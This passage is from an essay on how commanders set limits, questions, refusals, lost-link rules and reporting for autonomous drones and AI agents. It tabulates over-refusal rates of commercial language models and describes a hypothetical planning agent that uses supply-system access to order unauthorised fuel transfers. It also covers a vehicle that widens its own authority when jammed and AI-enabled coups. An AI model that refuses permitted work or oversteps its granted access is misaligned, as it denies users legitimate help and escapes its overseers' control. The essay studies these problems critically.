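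If five drones each gave a twenty-second backbrief, they would take up 100 seconds of the lieutenant's attention before any of them moved. The backbrief for a familiar play need only state the values that have changed since the play was last used. An orchestrator can also give one backbrief for a whole group, which should include anything that a subagent could not accept.

### Five conditions for accepting

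Briggs and Scheutz, who work on robots at Tufts University, list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a directive:

- Knowledge: it knows how to do the task.
- Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
- Goal priority and timing: it is able to do it now.
- Social role and obligation: its role obliges it to do this for this person.
- Normative permissibility: the task does not violate any principle it must respect.

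Suppose the mortar sergeant tells the drone to mark a barn with its laser so that the mortars can aim at it. The drone has a program for marking buildings, so it has the knowledge. Its laser works and it has a clear view, so it has the capacity. It is busy watching the road, but the lieutenant's orders put fire missions first and let the mortar sergeant direct the laser. The remaining condition is permissibility, which is in doubt because the camera recorded two small figures going into the barn four minutes earlier.

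A good reply would be: "I can mark the barn. Two people, probably children, went in at 06:12 and have not come out. Do you still want it marked?" The lieutenant should get a copy. The sergeant probably didn't know about the children, and telling him is likely to do more good than refusing without explanation.

Briggs and Scheutz put a simple version of these checks into a Nao, a small humanoid robot. Its central rule is

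obligated to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone → adopt X as a goal

In one demonstration, a robot was obliged to do what its supervisor wanted, except for tasks reserved for an administrator, but was permitted not to act if there was danger. It sat and stood on command. When a person told it to walk forward at the edge of a surface, it started the task, but its sonar found nothing ahead and it replied that it could not go on because there was "no support ahead". When the person repeated the command, the robot had the hazard in memory and objected before trying. The person then said, "I will catch you," and the robot walked forward.

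The robot did well to give a reason, because the person then knew what would change its answer. But it also accepted the promise without question. A soldier could overcome an armed robot's objection in the same way, by telling it that the barn is empty. A military machine would need to determine whether the speaker could know this, and to record who said it.

The safety rule would also fail in a war because it treats any act that might harm anyone as unsafe. A machine using it would object to every fire mission, lawful or not. Briggs and Scheutz present the work as a proof of concept, with explanations partly written by hand, and they planned wider tests. The work supports the list of conditions as a design for dialogue, but it does not show that a robot can judge whether the fifth condition is met.

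### When to ask

Every question uses some of the commander's attention, so a machine needs a rule for when to guess instead. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed that software should compare the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. If an answer always settles the matter, the machine should ask when

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

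Suppose a lieutenant tells a drone to watch "the junction", which could mean either of two places. Going to the wrong one would waste twenty minutes of watching, while asking which she meant would take thirty seconds of her time. If she values a minute of her attention as much as four minutes of watching, asking is as bad as losing two minutes of watching, so the drone should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2/20, or 10%. Under fire, she might value a minute of her attention as much as twenty minutes of watching, which would raise the threshold to 10/20, or 50%. A wrong guess may also do more harm under fire, which would bring the threshold back down.

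The drone also needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and language models can be confidently mistaken. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Allen Ren and colleagues, describes a method in which a language model proposes several next steps for a robot. The software then uses past examples to narrow these to a set that includes a correct step at a rate the user chooses, such as 90% of the time. If only one step remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks for help. The rate holds only if new situations resemble the past examples, which an enemy will try to prevent.

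A question can also go unanswered. Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe studied this problem in the early 2000s with software assistants that managed a research group's meetings. An assistant that handed a decision to a busy person and waited could hold up everyone else. The researchers had the assistants plan for getting no reply, for example by postponing the meeting to gain time and then making the decision themselves. A drone that asks a question should likewise set a deadline and state what it will do if nobody replies.

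A drone's questions are usually least disruptive before launch, when the lieutenant is already thinking about the task. They are also quicker to answer as choices ("North junction or south?") than as open requests for guidance. But Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams found in 2018 that a robot's clarifying questions can shift people's moral judgments. If a drone asks which of two barns to mark when both have children inside, it implies that marking either would be acceptable. The drone should object first and ask about details afterwards.

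### Refusing an unlawful order

Refusing an order is more contentious than questioning one, because the machine can do the task and a person with authority still wants it done.

Human soldiers have a narrow duty to refuse orders. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys risks being wrong. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war gives the example of an order to fire on the shipwrecked, which a sailor can recognise as a crime without consulting a lawyer.

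Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, tried to give armed robots something similar. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs credits him with much of the early work on the subject. Arkin's "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of the robot that chooses actions and the part that fires. It checks each proposed shot against stored rules from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The shot goes ahead only if the robot's orders require it and no rule forbids it. The governor can also choose the weapon and firing position that it estimates will do the least harm to civilians. However, it depends on the robot's perception, so if the software has labelled a farmer with a rake as a rifleman, the shot may satisfy every rule.

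Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue more broadly in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that helps. The argument applies especially to armies, because they rely on punishment and conscience to keep subordinates within the law, and prison does not deter software as it does human henchmen.

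In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. A force of machines loyal to one leader would remove that check. Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to obey the law rather than an individual, and several people to share control over its instructions.

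How urgently this safeguard is needed depends on how many people it still takes to run a machine force. Ukraine's small swarms have had about as many crew as drones, and those crews can still refuse orders. But an army with a hundred vehicles per supervisor will have lost most of the people who could refuse, and adding the safeguard then would be hard if the army's leader benefits from not having it.

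The objections to refusal are mostly practical. The first is that machines may judge the law badly. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, gave 21 language models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The models they list averaged between 81.1% and 95.4% correct across the categories. They were good at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, but did worse at weighing competing values or applying proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

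Newer models would probably score higher, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 shared the top score. But the test also makes the problem easier by stating the facts and offering three answers. In one question, the unit already knows that an attack will probably kill 15 civilians. The camera on the drone at the barn shows two small shapes, and the drone may have no information that a machine gun on the upper floor is firing at the company. The order to mark the barn could be a crime or a lawful attack, depending on facts the sergeant has but the drone doesn't.

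Because unlawful orders are rare, most of the orders that even an accurate machine refused would be lawful. Suppose one order in a thousand is unlawful, and a machine refuses 95% of unlawful orders and 5% of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse about ten unlawful ones and 500 lawful ones, so 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. For even half of its refusals to be correct, it could refuse only about one lawful order in a thousand.

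An enemy could also provoke refusals. If a drone will not mark any vehicle with a red cross as a target, the enemy can paint red crosses on missile launchers. Using that disguise to kill would be a war crime, but the drone would still not mark the launchers. Human soldiers face the same tricks, but they differ in experience and suspicion, whereas a thousand drones running the same model could all make the same mistake at once.

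The last objection is that letting machines refuse orders weakens a commander's authority. If she can't predict whether her machines will carry out an order, she can't make reliable commitments to neighboring units. Whoever wrote the refusal rules also influences her operation without being accountable for its result.

These objections count heavily against a machine that refuses every order of doubtful legality, but much less against one with a duty as narrow as the sailor's. Such a machine could question doubtful orders but refuse only orders to carry out one of a short list of acts that no plausible fact would excuse, such as firing on people it has identified as shipwrecked or helping to arrest a legislature. When it refuses, it should simply not act, and should notify both the sender and the sender's superior. Someone who can check the facts should be able to correct a mistaken identification,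 and the machine should log that person's name. But the leader whose orders the list restrains must not be able to delete the list alone, or it will offer no protection against a coup.

### How often language models refuse

Commercial language models already refuse military requests, often for reasons that have little to do with the law of war. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers would commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. They tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that some of the models answered, refused, deflected with a vague or evasive reply, or left blank.

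| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1 | 41.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Among the public models, DeepSeek R1 refused least often and Nova 2 Lite most often. Grok refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering. Deflections may be worse than refusals for commanders, who can mistake a vague answer for a complete one.

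In the tests by Johns and colleagues, by contrast, no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. The two results are compatible, because FitzGerald and colleagues chose questions that models were likely to refuse, while Johns and colleagues reviewed theirs to remove violent content. Neither figure is the rate an army would see in ordinary use. Refusal rates also depend on how a question is worded. DeepSeek R1 refused only 8.9% of another 1,500 questions, which language models had written as variations on the veterans' originals. Johns and colleagues found that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger refusals in some models, even when the question concerned lawful orders.

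FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose ones refuse too much. However, one of its own models refused 96.7% of the questions, so a model made for military use does not necessarily refuse less. All the models in the table have since had successors, and suppliers often give armed forces different versions from those they sell to the public. A unit should therefore measure refusals on the version it will use, with its own routine orders, and count deflections and blank responses separately.

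### Limits set by a supplier

A supplier can restrict a machine by writing limits into the contract, training the model to refuse, or keeping a way to switch it off. These restrictions affect a commander very differently, and the difference mattered in the 2026 dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic over restrictions on military use of Claude. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Its terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped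 most of them but kept those two. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and his department designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, a technical warning that the department could test for itself. It also said that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that dropping the limits would contradict the company's values. Testing cannot settle a disagreement over those reasons. The department answered that the government, not a company, decides which lawful operations to carry out.

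The department also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The district court found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not do so. Anthropic has no access to a deployed model and cannot see what the department asks Claude. The limits on Claude's use were purely contractual. The department also said that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. It later traced this claim to a December 2025 meeting where, by its account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit.

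A commander can plan around a contractual limit that she knows about in advance, much as she plans around the range of a gun. But having to telephone a company executive for permission during an attack would put that executive into the chain of command. Trained refusals are harder to classify, because the supplier fixes them before delivery but the commander may discover them only when she gives the order. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a platoon may not have time to wait for a fix.

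The courts have so far split. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She said the department could still choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the think tank America First Policy Institute that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

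A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

That fear applies more to trained refusals than to the two limits in the contract, which could not shut anything down. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, so they have a chance to find such refusals. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports the government lawyers' reply that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware. Their objection has some merit, because a change of wording can change whether a model refuses. But the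 same is true of models from suppliers that set no limits on use, and several of those in the table refused far more often than Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

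Whatever the court decides, armies will keep buying machines that their makers have restricted. A commander can accept such a restriction if the supplier states it before the sale, the army tests for it, and nobody has to ask the supplier for permission during an operation. The battalion's order should then list the restriction among the machine's limits of authority, so that the lieutenant knows about it before the drone refuses an order.

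## Setting what the machine may decide when it cannot ask

A commander can leave gaps in a machine's limits of authority while the radio works, because the machine can refer doubtful cases to her. If the radio fails, the machine has only the instructions she gave it beforehand. Suppose the lieutenant's drone is watching the east road when jamming cuts it off, and dust starts rising from the farm track. The drone could stay, go to look at the track, or fly back to report. The lieutenant should decide before take-off which of these it will do.

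### Writing the limits

A limit can apply to an action (the drone may not switch on its laser), a place (it stays on the near bank), a time (it leaves at 06:30) or a risk (its chance of being seen may not exceed one in ten). A limit can also depend on whether anyone could undo the result. A risk limit depends on the machine's own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong, so it is often safer to limit something the machine can measure, such as its height or its distance from the enemy.

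Reversibility is probably the most useful test of what a machine may decide when it can't ask. A drone that goes to the wrong track can fly back, and the platoon has lost a few minutes of watching, but if it marks the wrong barn for the mortars, nobody can call back the shells. A machine out of contact can therefore have more freedom over steps it can undo. Even those steps need a time limit, since trucks may come down the road while the drone is away.

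Each limit also needs an outcome, and five outcomes cover most cases:

- Act: take the step without telling anyone.
- Act and report: take the step and tell the commander.
- Ask: propose the step and wait for an answer.
- Hold: leave this step out and carry on with the rest of the task.
- Abort: give up the task and go to a safe place or state.

"Ask" is incomplete by itself, because there may be nobody to answer. The lieutenant's table for the drone therefore needs two columns of outcomes.

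| Step | With a working link | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Change height or position to keep the east road in view | Act | Act |
| Leave the road to look at the farm track | Ask | Act for up to three minutes, then go back to the road |
| Cross the river | Ask | Hold |
| Mark a target with the laser | Ask | Hold |
| Stay on after 06:30 | Ask | Abort and fly home |
| Fly home because the battery is down to 25% | Act and report | Act, and report on landing |
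| Anything else | Ask | Hold |

The last row matters most because nobody can list every case. The lieutenant should also rank the limits, since they can conflict. In a strong headwind, for example, the drone might have enough battery to get home only by crossing the river. The lieutenant won't have time to write all this for each flight, but the platoon can keep a standard table and change a row or two.

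### Why one level of autonomy is too coarse

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a scale that described a machine's freedom with a single number from 1 to 10. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

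In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed setting a separate level of automation for each of four functions, which Richard and colleagues list as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The lieutenant's drone could have a high level for pointing its camera, a fairly high one for recognising vehicles, and a low one for choosing what the mortars hit. With one level for the whole drone, she would have to either approve every camera movement or let the drone choose targets on its own.

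Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, similarly argue that a system can have autonomous functions without being autonomous as a whole, and that its level of autonomy should vary with the phase of the mission. They would give a machine more latitude to gather and sort intelligence, and require immediate human approval when it designates or engages a target. But their model relies on field supervisors who stay in real-time contact and can override the machine, which is impossible once the link fails.

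Separate levels for each function still do not account for place, time or loss of the communications link. Levels 5 and 6 roughly match a human in the loop and a human on the loop, so a radio failure stops a machine at level 5 but not one at level 6.

### What the machine is able to do

A written limit doesn't physically stop an agent from taking actions that its tools allow but that its commander never authorized. Suppose an officer asks a planning agent to find fuel for the battalion's crossing. He means for it to search the records, but its login to the supply system also lets it issue transfer orders. If a transfer is the quickest way to get the fuel, the agent may order one, and another battalion's trucks will drive off with fuel that no person decided to move.

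Richard and colleagues describe two ways this gap can arise. An agent may gain access to tools and databases beyond those that testers certified. And when someone delegates a high-level goal, it is often unclear which actions the goal authorises.

The best remedy is to enforce the limit outside the agent. The supply system can give the agent a read-only login, and the drone's autopilot can reject any waypoint beyond the river, even if the planning software has misread the order. Richard and colleagues think that testers may be able to vouch for such executable constraints once the methods mature, though not for an agent's behaviour in general. Some limits, such as "don't frighten the villagers", can't be enforced by an autopilot setting. A commander should know which rows of the table are enforced by a barrier and which depend only on the machine following instructions.

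### The casualty evacuation

In a fictional evacuation described by Hepworth and colleagues, an uncrewed ground vehicle has to take a soldier who is unconscious after an attack to surgery. The scenario shows how easily an order that sounds precise can leave the important cases undecided.

The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily see the vehicle and might also direct more fire at the rest of the unit. Another runs off-road under trees, but debris may block it. The third is well hidden but steep and slow, and could use up the vehicle's energy. The commander sees estimates of each route's time, energy use, and chances of detection and breakdown. After trying changes such as a different speed, the commander chooses the route under the trees.

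The order puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report immediately if its exposure to detection rises above "nominal limits". It must "notify me with a recommendation" if deviating from the planned route adds more than 5% to the total travel time. The vehicle gives a backbrief and sets off.

The trail is unusually dry, so the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3% to the travel time. It tells the commander, who agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the trail, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message about the detour, but almost at once a warning shows that the message has not arrived. It sends another, stating that it is in a communications dead zone and is starting the detour immediately. The commander receives the notification while the vehicle is partway round and approves the detour. The soldier reaches the surgeons.

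Hepworth and colleagues don't give the length of the trip. If it takes 40 minutes, then

limit: 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes

slower driving: 0.02 × 40 to 0.03 × 40 = 0.8 to 1.2 minutes

detour: 0.07 × 40 = 2.8 minutes

So the vehicle exceeds its limit by 48 seconds, and the order leaves it unclear whether such a small overrun is allowed.

A subordinate told to "notify" its commander can send the message and drive on without asking for approval. Hepworth and colleagues read more into the order, since they describe the vehicle as seeking guidance and the detour as originally unapproved. The vehicle broke the order if the commander wanted to be asked, but it needed no approval if the commander only wanted to know.

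The order also leaves unclear whether separate delays should be added together. The slower driving and the detour together add 9 to 10%, or about four minutes. But if the vehicle's figure of 7% already includes the slower driving, the detour itself adds only 4 to 5%, and the vehicle did not have to notify anyone. The limit also covers only deviations from the route, so the vehicle could slow down ten times on the planned track, add 3% each time, and arrive twelve minutes late without reaching the limit.

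The order's most serious gap is that it has no rule for a lost link. The vehicle fills this gap by relaxing its own limits, which Hepworth and colleagues call a "failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy". Engineers normally mean the opposite by "fail-safe". A railway signal, for instance, is designed to show "stop" when it loses its control current. If a machine gains authority whenever its radio fails, an enemy can increase that authority by jamming the radio.

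The vehicle's choice looks good partly because the story ends well. The commander might have just learned that enemy soldiers had moved into the woods beside the detour. The later approval is weak evidence that the choice was right, because refusing by then would have meant turning a wounded man around.

A strict fail-safe rule would be worse here, however, since the vehicle would stop at the tree with a patient who needs surgery. The commander has to decide beforehand how much extra freedom the vehicle gets. A percentage is a poor way to set it, because it depends on the length of the trip and not on the patient. Suppose the medic wants the soldier in surgery within 50 minutes, which leaves ten minutes to spare. The commander could then give this order:

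"Take the casualty to the field hospital by the route under the trees. He must reach surgery within 50 minutes. Stay concealed as long as you can still meet that time. If his vital signs drop below the medic's threshold, put speed first. Never enter the marked minefields. Add up all delays, whatever the cause, and compare the total with the 40-minute plan."

| Total delay | If the commander answers | If no answer comes within 30 seconds |
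|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 minutes | Act and report | Act, and report when the link returns |
| Over 2 and up to 8 minutes | Ask, with a recommendation | Take the recommended route, and report when the link returns |
| Over 8 minutes | Ask, with a recommendation | Go back to the last place with a link if it is less than a minute away. Otherwise take the fastest route outside the minefields |

The vehicle does not wait for an answer when the delay is two minutes or less. Under this order, it would slow down for the dust and report a delay of about one minute. The detour would bring the total to 3.8 minutes, so the vehicle would ask, wait 30 seconds and go. It would arrive after about 44 minutes. Its actions would be almost the same as in the story, but the commander would have authorised them in advance, and an investigator could check each step against the table.

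### Choosing a lost-link rule

The table works for a vehicle with one urgent job. Other machines need a different rule, and each of the usual rules is dangerous in some situations.

| Rule | Suits | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | Short flights near the platoon | The enemy follows the machine home or feeds it false GPS signals |
| Loiter until the link comes back | Brief gaps, such as when a hill blocks the signal | The battery is low, the enemy can shoot at it, or friendly shells will pass through its position |
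| Continue the task | Harmless tasks with a fixed end | The commander has cancelled the task, or people have moved into the area |
| Revert to key tasks | Jamming that the planners expected | The key tasks no longer serve the operation |
| Abort by landing, stopping or shutting down | Machines that are dangerous while they move | The machine carries a casualty, blocks a road or could fall into enemy hands |

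The drone in Corbett's essay for the Modern War Institute combines two of these rules. It reverts to its key tasks and, once it has found a target, heads back towards its operator until it reconnects. This delivers the information despite the jamming, but the flight path also indicates the operator's direction. A unit could instead give the drone a meeting point off to one side, within radio range.

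Rules can also apply in sequence. The lieutenant's drone might keep watching the road for the first 30 seconds, in case the interruption is brief. It could then spend two minutes trying to reconnect from a higher position, return to watching the road until 06:30 or until the battery is down to 25%, and fly home via a point a kilometre west of the platoon. If the first timer is too short, the drone will leave its post every time a truck blocks the signal, but if it is too long, the platoon will wait for warnings the drone cannot send.

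Everyone who works near the machine needs to know its rule. During the gap, the lieutenant can't see the drone's position, so the rule is her only guide to where it is. The mortar crew needs to know the rule too, or they may fire through the airspace the drone is climbing into.

A link can also fail in only one direction. A machine that can't send may still be able to receive, so it should keep listening and obey an order to stop.

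A software agent usually has a working connection, but the officer it needs to ask may be asleep or busy. Waiting often does little harm, because the agent has no battery to run down and is not under fire, but it can do harm if the agent has already started something. If the agent has had trucks loaded with fuel and then stops because nobody approves the destination, the trucks sit in the open. The agent should finish or undo the step it has begun, whichever its orders specify, and then wait.

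### Deciding in advance, as patients do

A commander beside a burning vehicle has little time to make decisions about minefields and timers. In *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes making such decisions long beforehand and recording them in a document that the commander signs. She links the idea to "meaningful human command", a doctrine about who bears responsibility for autonomous systems.

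Her model comes from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding, in case they later become unable to decide for themselves. An advance control directive would record what a machine is allowed to do while nobody can intervene. People may be unable to intervene because the radio is down, because the machine is working too fast for them to follow, as in defence against a cyberattack, or because it is working so slowly that nobody could stay alert, as on a long undersea patrol.

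To write a directive, a commander would work through the possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and people who know the operation. The simulation would slow fast events down and speed slow ones up, so that people could judge each decision at a human pace. The directive would then set out:

- the machine's abilities and weaknesses, and the terrain and weather it suits
- the types of mission it may carry out, with their legal limits
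- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- safety procedures, and what to do with a damaged machine
- what the machine must record

Writing the first directive for a machine would take a lot of work, but later ones could reuse much of it. Devitt argues that if a use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should state the justification so that others can examine it. She does not argue for any particular weapon.

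Devitt acknowledges that the idea's weakness is the unforeseen case. She cites "a wealth of evidence" that advance care directives have failed to improve the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and a conversation years earlier rarely covers what happens. War is at least as hard to predict. She answers that people can limit a machine to functions they can plan for, and that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind.

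This solves only part of the problem, because the situation can change even if the machine doesn't. A patient's relative or doctor can also read the directive at the bedside and work out what the patient would have wanted, while a machine out of contact has to apply the directive alone.

Devitt considers an autonomous vessel that comes near a stranded ship carrying civilians. Helping them would give away the vessel's position. If nobody thought of this beforehand, the vessel will probably sail on. Devitt holds that commanders must take responsibility for a machine's inaction as well as its actions. Planners can add shipwrecks to the next directive, but it will still miss other situations.

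Devitt disagrees with Hepworth and colleagues about what should happen in those gaps. Devitt's machine cannot deviate from the actions its commander has authorised, while Hepworth and colleagues' casualty vehicle relaxes its limits to serve the commander's intent. Devitt's rule is safer for most weapons, because holding fire usually means a missed target and a wrong shot can't be undone. If an ambulance does nothing, the patient may die. But even then the commander can write down the extra freedom beforehand, as in the revised order, instead of leaving the machine to infer it.

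Directives will also go out of date. For risks that testing cannot resolve, Richard and colleagues recommend a named owner and conditions under which the approval expires. A control directive needs both, and might lapse, for example, when the supplier updates the software or the enemy starts using a new type of vehicle.

### What US policy requires of weapons

American weapons are also subject to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive does not cover unarmed platforms such as the casualty vehicle or an ordinary camera drone.

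The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must pass rigorous testing and complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do that must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing, which matches the "abort" and "ask" fallbacks described for the lieutenant's drone. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before fielding. The main exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

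The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and according to Breaking Defense it does not prohibit any particular type of weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the directive's key phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition.

The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the 2012 version of the directive listed degraded communications among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost contact, the directive barred it from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 revision was longer and added a flowchart and a working group, but *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that the core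 of the directive had not changed.

A lost link can also change what kind of weapon a machine is. If it asks for approval before each shot while it has contact but chooses its own targets when jammed, it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon as soon as the jamming starts. Reviewers should therefore classify it by what it does without a link. But Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

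On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the department to update the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports a 90-day limit, which put the deadline in early September. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about a rapid update and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or weakened human judgment over the use of force.

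The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, terminate its operation and take manual control. Most of these controls require a working communications link. For a weapon out of radio range, the nearest equivalent is a limit built in before launch, such as a timer that ends its permission to fire.

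No replacement for the 2023 directive appears to be public as of early December 2026. Anyone designing an armed machine now should work from the 2023 requirements and make the lost-link rule a setting that the armed forces can tighten later without rebuilding the weapon.

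## Reporting status to the commander

Several rows in a machine's table of limits end with "act and report". That gives the commander little control unless the report arrives, makes sense and is true. Hepworth and colleagues list monitoring the situation and progress among the four functions of mission command, and a commander who can't see the machine has to monitor them through its reports. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) point out in *Humans and Autonomy* that the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required interfaces to "provide traceable feedback on system status". That wording leaves the designer to decide what the feedback contains.

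### What a report has to carry

Suppose the lieutenant's drone has been watching the east road since six. At 06:10 it sends a report with six parts.

| Part | The drone's report | Closest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Position and health | "South of the east road. Battery 41%, camera working." | Report on the unit's own condition |
| Progress | "Watching since 06:00. No vehicles seen." | Situation report |
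| Change of plan, with the reason | "Moved 300 metres south at 06:07 because fog covers the junction." | Situation report |
| Forecast | "Expect to stay until 06:30 and leave with 30% battery." | The commander's estimate in a situation report |
| Confidence | "I can see about 60% of the road." | Grading of an intelligence report |
| Needs | "Post a sentry at the junction if you want the rest covered." | Request for support |

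Soldiers spread this information over several standard reports. When American troops see an enemy, they report size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment (SALUTE). They report their own condition as liquids, ammunition, casualties and equipment (LACE). For a drone, the equivalents would be battery, payload, damage and sensors. NATO intelligence staffs grade a source's reliability with a letter and the credibility of its information with a number, so they can mark information as doubtful even when its source is reliable. A machine could use the same formats, which soldiers would need no new training to read.

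The formats don't specify what is worth reporting, so armies also use the commander's critical information requirements, a short list of what the commander has to know to make a decision. American doctrine divides them into questions about the enemy and surroundings, called priority intelligence requirements, and questions about the commander's own side, called friendly force information requirements. The lieutenant might have one of each: "Are vehicles coming towards the ford?" and "Has any machine stopped doing its task?"

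A machine needs these questions as thresholds, and the decision behind each question supplies the number. If trucks approach, the lieutenant will clear the crossing, which takes six minutes. Allow one more minute for the report to reach her and for her to read it. Trucks at 30 km/h cover half a kilometre a minute, so

warning distance = 0.5 × (6 + 1) = 3.5 km

The drone should report any vehicle that comes within 3.5 km of the ford. If its camera reaches only 2 km, it can't meet this requirement from the ford, and the commander should learn this before she relies on it. The calculation also helps shorten the list of things to report. If no answer to a question would change what she does, the machine can log the answer instead of reporting it to her.

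### What, why and what next

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the model that most military research on machine reports has used since. They were working for the US Army Research Laboratory and wanted a way to decide what an interface should show about an intelligent agent. They started from Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. Their model, usually shortened to SAT, has three matching levels of information about the agent:

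- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, goals, plans and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 is what it expects: the likely outcome, the chance of success, and how uncertain these predictions are.

In the drone's report, the position and progress are level 1, the fog is level 2, and the battery forecast and the 60% are level 3. The request for a sentry doesn't clearly fit any level. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) later extended the model to cover who is responsible for what and to have the human share goals and reasons with the machine too.

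Endsley's levels build on each other, but an operator may not need all three of Chen's levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

They also warn that more transparency need not produce more trust. A report that shows a machine is unreliable should lower the commander's trust in it. A better measure than trust is whether people accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting bad advice is called misuse, and rejecting good advice is called disuse. If a display reduces one but increases the other, it has only made people more cautious or more credulous.

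### How much explanation helps

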